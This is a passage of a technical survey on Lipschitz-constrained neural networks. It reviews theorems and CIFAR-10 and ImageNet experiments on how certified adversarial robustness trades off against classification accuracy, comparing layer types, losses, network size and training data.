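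## Mathematical arguments about the cost in accuracy

Designers know how to build a network with L = 1, but it is less clear whether such a network has to be less accurate. Theorems that seem to disagree on this rarely contradict each other, because they address different causes of lost accuracy. The four possible causes are that images of different classes lie too close together, there are too few training examples, the constrained layers cannot represent the right function, or the training loss gives more weight to large margins than to correct answers.

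### Images that lie close together

If two inputs are a distance r apart and an embedding places their vectors a distance s apart, then L is at least s/r by definition. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) similarly points out that if two training examples of different classes are very close together, a classifier that gets both right must have a large constant near them.

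Suppose a shop sells two shades of off-white paint. Its 224-by-224-pixel photographs of the tins are identical except in a 100-by-100 patch, where every colour value differs by one level. The distance between the photographs is √30,000/255, or about 0.68. An embedding that places their vectors 1 apart needs L ≥ 1/0.68, or about 1.47. With L = 1, the vectors can be at most 0.68 apart. An attacker who can change an image by 0.68 can turn one photograph into the other, so no system can both tell the two paints apart and withstand that attack.

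Photographs that look almost the same to a person can still be far apart in l2 distance. Suppose photographs of two memory cards differ only in the printed capacity, and the digits change 60 pixels by 0.8 in each of the three colour values. The photographs are then 0.8 · √180, or about 10.7, apart. Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so even the largest possible separation requires only L ≥ 0.19.

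In the standard test sets, images of different classes are mostly well separated. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at an l2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A classifier could therefore withstand perturbations of up to half that distance, 2.29, on these images, while the usual tests use perturbations of up to 0.14 or 0.5.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made similar measurements in the l-infinity norm. Their datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet.

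| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures exclude a few bad examples, including identical SVHN images with different labels. The distance between such images is zero, so no function with a finite Lipschitz constant can separate them.

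Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are well separated. Let h be half the smallest distance between images of different classes (h = 0.106 for CIFAR-10). The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by h, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An unperturbed image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation smaller than h changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score. The scores have a local Lipschitz constant of 1/h, and the guaranteed radius, h, is more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

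In this proof, "the nearest image of that class" means the nearest of all the images the class could ever contain, and nobody has such a collection. A program that has only the training images would mistake a cat for a dog if the cat were 0.5 from the nearest training image of a dog but 0.6 from the nearest one of a cat. The theorem therefore proves that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Yang's group also caution that real tasks may be harder than curated benchmarks.

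Even when classes are well separated, accuracy and robustness conflict if the required radius is large enough. For example, suppose a dataset has ten points on a line: three positive ones at 0, two negative ones at 1, two positive ones at 2 and three negative ones at 3. A classifier that gets all ten right cannot withstand a perturbation of 1.2 at any of them, because each has a neighbour of the opposite class at distance 1. A classifier that labels everything below 1.5 positive and everything else negative gets only six right, but all six withstand the perturbation. The highest possible robust accuracy for perturbations of this size is 60%, and any classifier that reaches it must get the other four points wrong.

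### Features that an attacker can reverse

The best-known argument for an unavoidable loss of accuracy uses overlapping classes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task with two equally likely labels, 1 and −1, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak features is normally distributed, with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

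With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy of the sign to 0.13%.

Any highly accurate classifier for this task is vulnerable to the attack. Suppose a classifier misclassifies only 1% of unperturbed inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of unperturbed inputs, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of those wrong. On the other 95%, the strong feature is correct, but the attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label. These attacked inputs look exactly like unperturbed inputs of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier gets an attacked input right only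 when it would get the matching unperturbed one wrong, which happens at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data cannot raise these limits, because the proof applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Yang's group reply that these classes are not separated, whereas the classes in real image datasets are. The result also depends on the l-infinity norm. A change of 0.06 in each of 10,000 features has an l2 length of 6, and an attacker limited to an l2 length of 1 reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy only to 97.7%. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating how much accuracy is lost by keeping the l2 constant small.

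Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, ordinary networks may get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse, and that robust training stops networks from using those features. The distances between images do not force a loss of accuracy on the standard benchmarks at the usual perturbation budgets, but they can in a catalogue full of near-duplicates.

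### Too few training examples

A network may be robust on its training images but much less robust on new ones. Yang and colleagues found this in a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images, where an ordinary network reached 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scored about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. The training results show that it had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on the images it had seen.

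Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. With one robust training method on SVHN, it raised test accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean test accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. The ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean test accuracy, which was still 2.6 percentage points higher.

More data does not always reduce the difference in clean accuracy. Tsipras's group found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on few MNIST images, but reduced it on the full training sets. Perhaps the ordinary networks gained more from the extra images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate linear classifier. Even on these tasks, learning a robust classifier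 takes more data than learning an accurate one.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the amount of data to the size of the network. Suppose a function with p adjustable parameters is fitted to n examples with d numbers each, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the mean squared training error is below σ² by an amount e, then with high probability L is at least about

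(e/σ) √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. With p close to n, which is enough to fit the labels, L has to be of order √d. A constant L requires about nd parameters, d times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions that keeps a smooth function close to its average on almost all inputs. The chance that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by more than t shrinks like exp(−dt²/L²), up to a constant in the exponent. Suppose each label is randomly 1 or −1. A function that is usually near 1 will almost never be near −1, so its chance of matching all n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit all the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

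The bound is close to the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random examples are almost always at least 1 apart, so a function can store the examples with their labels and put a smooth bump around each example. This takes n(d + 1) numbers and keeps L constant.

The theorem also requires that the function have a single output and change smoothly with its parameters, and that the parameters not be extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the case with no limit on the weights, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers other input distributions.

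The law depends on the noise in the labels, because without it the network might be able to fit every label with a smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. The law therefore limits how smoothly a network can memorise noisy labels. It doesn't show that a smooth network must be less accurate on test data, since fitting random errors in the labels doesn't help on new images.

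Bubeck and Sellke also estimate that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust models of 2021, though they call this estimate speculative. It assumes a constant L for inputs with a length of about 1. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so a network with 10 million parameters would need an L of about 3.9 in those units. But a CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of 27.7, so the same bound is only about 0.14 in ordinary pixel units, which does not rule out a 1-Lipschitz network.

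### Functions that constrained layers can represent

Limiting L does not by itself restrict which classifications a network can make. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same predictions.

They also prove that if two classes occupy closed sets that don't touch, a 1-Lipschitz function can separate them perfectly, however complicated the boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the outline of a Koch snowflake, a jagged fractal. Another 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels for the CIFAR-100 training images with 99.96% accuracy.

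However, designers usually control the product bound rather than L itself. Huster and colleagues showed that this difference matters even for |x|, which has L = 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1), and the last layer multiplies the result by the row (1, 1). Both matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

For l-infinity norms, they prove that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a product bound below 2. Along any line through the input space, the sum of all the absolute changes in slope and the absolute slopes at the two ends is at most twice the product bound. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and is −1 and 1 at the ends, so the sum is 4 and the bound must be at least 2.

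Functions with more bends require a larger product bound. In the example with ten points on a line, a zigzag function can be 0.5 at the positive points and −0.5 at the negative ones, with straight lines between them and constant values beyond the ends. Its sign gives the class and L = 1, so the certified radius at every example is 0.5. Its slope changes by 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the product bound is at least 3. The classifier is still 100% accurate, but the product bound certifies a radius of at most 0.17 instead of 0.5.

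Huster's group extend the result to l2 by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its l-infinity norm. This is false for the column (1, 1), which has a spectral norm of √2 and an l-infinity norm of 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, give a valid argument for l2. They show that a plain ReLU network whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of at most 1 can compute a function with a slope of 1 almost everywhere only if that function is linear. Wherever a ReLU outputs zero, it blocks part of the slope, and later layers cannot amplify what is left.

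Sorting activations such as MaxMin solve this problem. A network can compute |x| by first multiplying x by the column (1, −1)/√2, which gives (x, −x)/√2. MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiplying by the row (1, −1)/√2 gives |x|. Both matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is exact.

The difference grows in higher dimensions. Anil and colleagues trained networks with 512 inputs to reproduce a cone with a slope of 1, and scored them on a measure where 1 is perfect. With three layers, ReLU scored 0.46, MaxMin scored 0.72, and a version that sorts all the neurons in a layer scored 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU still scored only 0.49, while MaxMin scored 0.88.

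They also prove that networks with sorting activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the proof constrains the rows of the weight matrices rather than their spectral norms. It was still an open question whether networks with constrained spectral norms, which are easier to train, can also approximate all these functions.

ReLU can also work if it is inside a suitable residual layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use the same kind of layer as CPL:

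x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1.

For W = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, this layer sorts a pair of numbers in descending order, as MaxMin does. Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. A network of such layers can therefore represent every single-output 1-Lipschitz function of this kind exactly, and approximate all other single-output 1-Lipschitz functions.

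One version of the theorem leaves the first layer's weights unlimited, although practical networks usually limit them. Another version limits the weights in every layer and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, but may need a great many layers. Neither version shows that training will find the right weights.

### The loss and its temperature

Networks with the same constraint can make very different predictions if their training losses differ. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and a single score f(x), this loss is

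log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))).

The temperature τ multiplies the score. If f is 1-Lipschitz, then τf has a Lipschitz constant of at most τ, so raising τ from 1 to 10 has the same effect on training as keeping τ = 1 and allowing L = 10. Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for low accuracy partly because most software uses τ = 1 by default.

For the ten examples on a line, τ determines which of two functions with L = 1 has the lower average loss. The zigzag gets all ten right with margins of 0.5. The straight line 1.5 − x gets six right with margins of 1.5 and four wrong by 0.5. At τ = 1, the average loss is 0.474 for the zigzag and 0.510 for the line, so minimizing the loss selects the zigzag. At τ = 0.1, the losses are 0.668 and 0.660, so it selects the line.

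When τ is very small, the loss is approximately log 2 − τ y f(x)/2, so minimising it maximises the average of y f(x), which counts margins on wrong answers as negative. This average is 0.7 for the line and 0.5 for the zigzag. Béthune's group prove that a classifier chosen this way can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even if the classes don't overlap. When τ is large, examples that are wrong or barely right dominate the loss, so training accuracy rises but margins can be small.

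Without a constraint, training with cross-entropy keeps increasing L. If the inputs are −1 and 1 with matching labels and the score is wx, the loss is log(1 + exp(−w)). This keeps falling as w grows, so no value of w minimizes it. In an ordinary network trained on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

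LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, uses the temperature to choose L. It builds on temperature scaling, which divides a trained classifier's scores by a number T to make its confidence match its accuracy. A large T therefore corresponds to a small τ. If the classifier is overconfident on held-out images, the best T is above 1.

LiST changes the constraint during training, because dividing a trained network's scores doesn't make it more robust. After each pass through the data, it finds the best T and replaces the limit L with L/T. This tightens the limit when the network is overconfident and loosens it when the network is underconfident, until T settles near 1. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other.

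Chiron's group also trained networks with fixed limits. The attacks had an l2 budget of 0.5, and the certificates cover a radius of 36/255.

| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Tightening the limit from L = 4 to L = 1 lowers accuracy in every column. As L increases above 4, clean accuracy rises while the other two fall. The formula M/(√2 L) shows why certified accuracy almost disappears. At L = 128, a certificate for this radius requires a margin of 25.6, but cross-entropy is already almost zero at a margin of 10, so training does little to increase the margin further.

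An extra term in the loss can shift the balance back toward certified accuracy. It subtracts 3 from the right class's score during training, so the network has to learn a larger margin between that class and the others. In LiST, this raised certified accuracy from 34.5% to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9%.

The best-calibrated L also depends on the amount of data. It fell from 34.7 with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to 15.7 with 10,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. Chiron's group have not proved that only one L gives T = 1, and the value they find depends on the network and the training method. That value makes the network's confidence accurate but doesn't maximise robustness.

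### Embeddings with many coordinates

Most of these theorems concern classifiers or functions with a single output, whereas an embedding may have 128 outputs. Béthune's group acknowledge that a limit on L does restrict a network that has to produce particular values, because the network can't rescale its outputs freely. An embedding whose vectors must have length 1 is restricted in the same way.

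For l2 distances, meeting the separation bound is enough for a suitable function to exist. If no two vectors chosen for the training images are further apart than L times the distance between their images, Kirszbraun's theorem, which Bubeck and Sellke use for single-output functions, guarantees an L-Lipschitz function on the whole input space that maps each training image to its chosen vector. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the function will place new images sensibly, or that a network with constrained layers can compute it.

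The approximation theorems only partly resolve the question about networks. A designer could approximate each coordinate with a separate 1-Lipschitz network, but an embedding with 128 such coordinates can have a Lipschitz constant of up to √128, or about 11.3. Dividing the embedding by √128 restores the limit of 1 but shrinks the certified radii and every distance between vectors by the same factor.

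Anil and colleagues cover vector outputs only when distances are measured in l-infinity. Murari and colleagues prove that their residual networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz embedding in l2, but the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. They leave enforcing the limit of 1 to future work. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extend the approach to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but state their main result for a single output.

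## Experiments on image classification

The theorems do not establish how much accuracy a real network loses when its Lipschitz constant is small. The most evidence comes from image classification, because researchers have tested constrained networks on the same few datasets and radii for years.

### What a radius of 36/255 covers

Most papers report certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. A perturbation of this length spread equally over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 36/√3072 levels, about two thirds of a level on a 256-level scale. Image files store only whole levels, so an attacker might instead change 1,296 values by one level each, or 36 values by six levels each. A person would be unlikely to notice either change. The other common radii, 72/255 and 108/255, allow uniform changes of about 1.3 and almost 2 levels.

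The same radius allows a smaller uniform change in a larger image. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a uniform change of length 36/255 moves each by less than a tenth of a level. A radius of 1 allows 0.66 of a level, about the same as 36/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) reports results on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The best network on Imagenette had a clean accuracy of 86.5% and a certified accuracy of 82.4% at 36/255. The best network on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, had accuracies of 76.9% and 66.3%. About 4% of the Imagenette images and 11% of the CIFAR-10 images were therefore classified correctly but not certified. Image size may explain part of this difference.

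### The highest scores so far

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, has the highest scores among networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound. These are the ImageNet results for networks trained for a radius of 36/255. LiResNet is an earlier residual network from the same group, and BRONet uses block reflector (BRO) layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
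|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt leads other networks trained without generated images by 3.6 points in certified accuracy. BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's lead is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained version reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet.

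On CIFAR-10 with generated training images, the largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

No later network of this kind appears to have beaten these scores. LiST, from July 2026, reaches 63.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 with a much smaller network. LipNeXt is the newest classifier design in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial.

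Randomized smoothing can certify more images, but each certificate holds only with a stated probability. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classifying, and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Smoothing also takes much more computation than a Lipschitz certificate, which needs only one run of the network. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) points out that for this reason researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

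### How far behind ordinary networks they are

On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt trained without generated images has a clean accuracy of 85.0%, eight points below the 92.95% of the ordinary ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, nearly matches the ResNet-18 at 92.7%. But ordinary networks also improve with size and data. Google's Vision Transformer had already reached 99.5% in 2020, after pretraining on about 300 million photographs.

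Constraining the Lipschitz constant lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet. ResNet-50, an ordinary network with about 26 million parameters, classifies roughly 76% of the validation images correctly, and Google's CoCa reached 91.0% in 2022 with far more training data. LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, which is 19 points below ResNet-50 and 34 below CoCa.

A classifier that Hu, Leino and colleagues used to sort training images allows a comparison across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It is an ordinary network pretrained on 940 million photographs, and they retrained only its last layer for each dataset. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has somewhat larger images in 200 classes.

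| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary pretrained network | Best LipNeXt, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 86% | 63.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 82% | 45.5% |

The gap grows from 1 point to 22 and then 36. Pretraining probably accounts for a good part of it, since an ordinary network without pretraining would also do worse on the harder datasets. The Tiny-ImageNet result also comes from a LipNeXt trained without generated images. Still, the small gap on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how much accuracy constrained networks lose on tasks with many classes.

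### Clean accuracy against larger radii

Two networks can differ greatly in ways that a single certified accuracy doesn't show. Hu and colleagues collected the following CIFAR-10 results, all for networks trained without generated images. SOC stands for skew orthogonal convolutions.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
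| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. The larger LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 13.4 points higher than AOL's, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius is 5.7 points lower. Which of the two is more robust therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, and their order switches between 72/255 and 108/255.

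The certified accuracies of CPL and AOL differ by 0.4 points at 36/255, the smallest radius. At 108/255, AOL's is 16 points higher, and its clean accuracy is 7 points lower than CPL's, so reporting only certified accuracy at the usual radius of 36/255 would make the two methods look equivalent.

The figures in the SLL row are uncertain. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* lists the same network at 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% for the three radii, which would put it ahead of AOL at the largest radius.

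### The type of layer

The networks in that table differ in size, loss and training time as well as in their layers, so it can't show which layer is best. Prach and colleagues removed most of these differences. They put seven types of layer into the same convolutional design, with the same loss and optimiser, and gave every network the same training time on one graphics processor. They tested each type of layer in networks of four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For every combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random training settings and kept the one that performed best on held-out images.

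The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy at radius 36/255 after 24 hours of training. Of the two layers not described earlier, BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution from small orthogonal matrices, and LOT makes a matrix V orthogonal by multiplying it by the inverse square root of VᵀV.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
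| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% |

The best and worst layers are about five points apart on each dataset, but the ranking of the layers differs between datasets. On Imagenette, CPL ranked first, and SOC ranked below BCOP and AOL.

Prach and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. SOC, CPL and SLL contain a direct path from input to output, and generally did better. AOL and LOT have no such path but start training close to the identity. BCOP and Cayley have neither property. Vanishing gradients do not seem to explain the differences, since the layers that can shrink signals (AOL, CPL and SLL) showed no sign of them. Slow layers complete fewer passes through the data, but this does not seem to explain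 the differences either, since SOC and LOT are both slow and were among the best.

The second-largest networks usually scored best, because the time limit allowed the largest ones fewer passes through the training data. LOT had no result at the largest size because it needed more than the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. Taking time and memory into account, the group recommends CPL for most purposes.

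More recent results suggest that the choice of layer matters even less when the rest of the design and training is good. Hu and colleagues reproduce results from the BRO paper for seven ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant, all in networks with 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 ranges only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. The Cayley network here scores 77.7%, compared with 61.4% for an older, smaller Cayley network trained without generated images. Both use the same formula for their orthogonal matrices, so the 16-point difference must come from the rest of the design and training.

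The choice of activation makes little difference to certified accuracy. The thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* proves that a commonly used activation has a theoretical weakness and proposes one without it, but the new activation barely improved certified scores. In LipNeXt, replacing the default activation with MaxMin lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.7%. Removing the shifts between neighbouring pixels lowers it to 53.6%, because without them the network can't combine information from different parts of the image until the final pooling.

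### The loss

The loss can change a network's behaviour far more than the layer. Prach and Lampert, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two settings of a single number in the loss:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

Their loss divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus t before comparing them with the correct answer. Suppose the scores for an image have a standard deviation of 0.01. With t = 0, the division raises this to 1, as it would for any other standard deviation, so widening the margins by scaling up the scores does not reduce the loss. With t = 0.1, the standard deviation after division is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. To reduce the loss, the network has to spread its scores further apart, which widens the margins.

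Both networks satisfy the same limit on L, but their clean accuracy differs by 16 points. Most of the accuracy loss in this experiment comes from requiring margins. Prach and Lampert found no value of t that did well on both measures.

LipNeXt also had lower clean accuracy on ImageNet when it was trained for a larger radius. Hu and colleagues trained one model for a radius of 36/255, which reached 57.0%, and another for a radius of 1, about seven times as large, which reached 41.0%. For both models, they set the largest radius during training to 1.5 times the target.

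The loss may also explain why AOL stands out among the CIFAR-10 networks. According to Brau and colleagues, raising the temperature in the loss introduced with AOL improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. When Prach's group used that loss for all seven layer types, AOL no longer stood out at a radius of 36/255, though they tuned the networks for that radius, not for larger ones.

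Newer losses are designed to use a limited margin more efficiently. EMMA, the loss used to train LipNeXt, adjusts the required margin for each rival class according to which one is currently the runner-up. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target, so that training focuses on the others.

### Network size

Before LipNeXt, making a constrained network larger soon stopped helping. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that LiResNet gained little from more than about a dozen blocks, and at that size it still couldn't fit the CIFAR-10 training images. They suspected that small amounts of slack in each layer's bound add up, so that a deep network's true constant is much lower than its limit. To address this, they added eight wide, fully connected layers near the end of the network.

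LipNeXt continues to improve at much larger sizes. Its tests of width and depth used 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1:

| Blocks | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Going from a width of 1,024 to 4,096 multiplies the parameters by 16 and adds 7.1 points of certified accuracy, or about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters. Going from 16 to 128 blocks adds about 0.7 points per doubling, with no gain beyond 64 blocks. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best, but all the combinations of width and depth tested were within 1.4 points of each other.

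This growth was practical because LipNeXt needs little extra computation to stay within its Lipschitz bound. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has 86 million parameters. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers at relatively high precision.

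Size accounts for only part of LipNeXt's advantage. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt is slightly smaller than BRONet, and their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 without generated images are within 0.1 points of each other. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255.

Enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy on a small dataset. Quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points, but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which the network learns large margins on the training images that don't carry over to new ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same increase improves the results at every radius.

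### Training data

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of dataset size by training on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Whenever they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of passes, so the total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the dataset added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

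Prach and Lampert's networks had enough capacity to fit the training images. After 3,000 passes without data augmentation, a fully connected network with AOL layers had almost perfect certified accuracy on those images, even at a radius of 1, though its results on test images were far worse. LiResNet failed to fit the training set, but it may not have been trained for long enough, since Prach and Lampert note that fitting the images robustly takes a very large number of passes.

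One experiment on why robust learning needs more data trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on images reduced to some of their principal components. These components are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
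| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |

The patterns remaining in the last row contain only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of the test images from them. A certified network can't use them, because an attacker can erase or reverse patterns that small within the radius. Its accuracy is 9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. It has to rely on the stronger patterns, which are harder to learn from. With the first 16 components, the ordinary network fits 99% of the training images but classifies only 43% of the test images correctly.

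The proof in the same paper constructs an extreme case of this. With 50,000 training examples, each input has 22 coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and a 23rd that is very small. The label is a random but fixed function of the first 22, and the sign of the last coordinate always matches it. An ordinary classifier can use that sign alone. An attacker can set the small coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the other 22, which have 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%.

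CIFAR-10 is much less extreme, but simple methods still face a severe shortage of data. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between images that the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a new image to typically have a training image within a distance of about 1.

In place of new photographs, researchers use images from diffusion models. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained such a model on each dataset's own training images and had the pretrained classifier discard the fifth of its output that least resembled the intended class. Adding these images to the training data for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt had the following effect on CIFAR-10:

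| Training data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| With generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |

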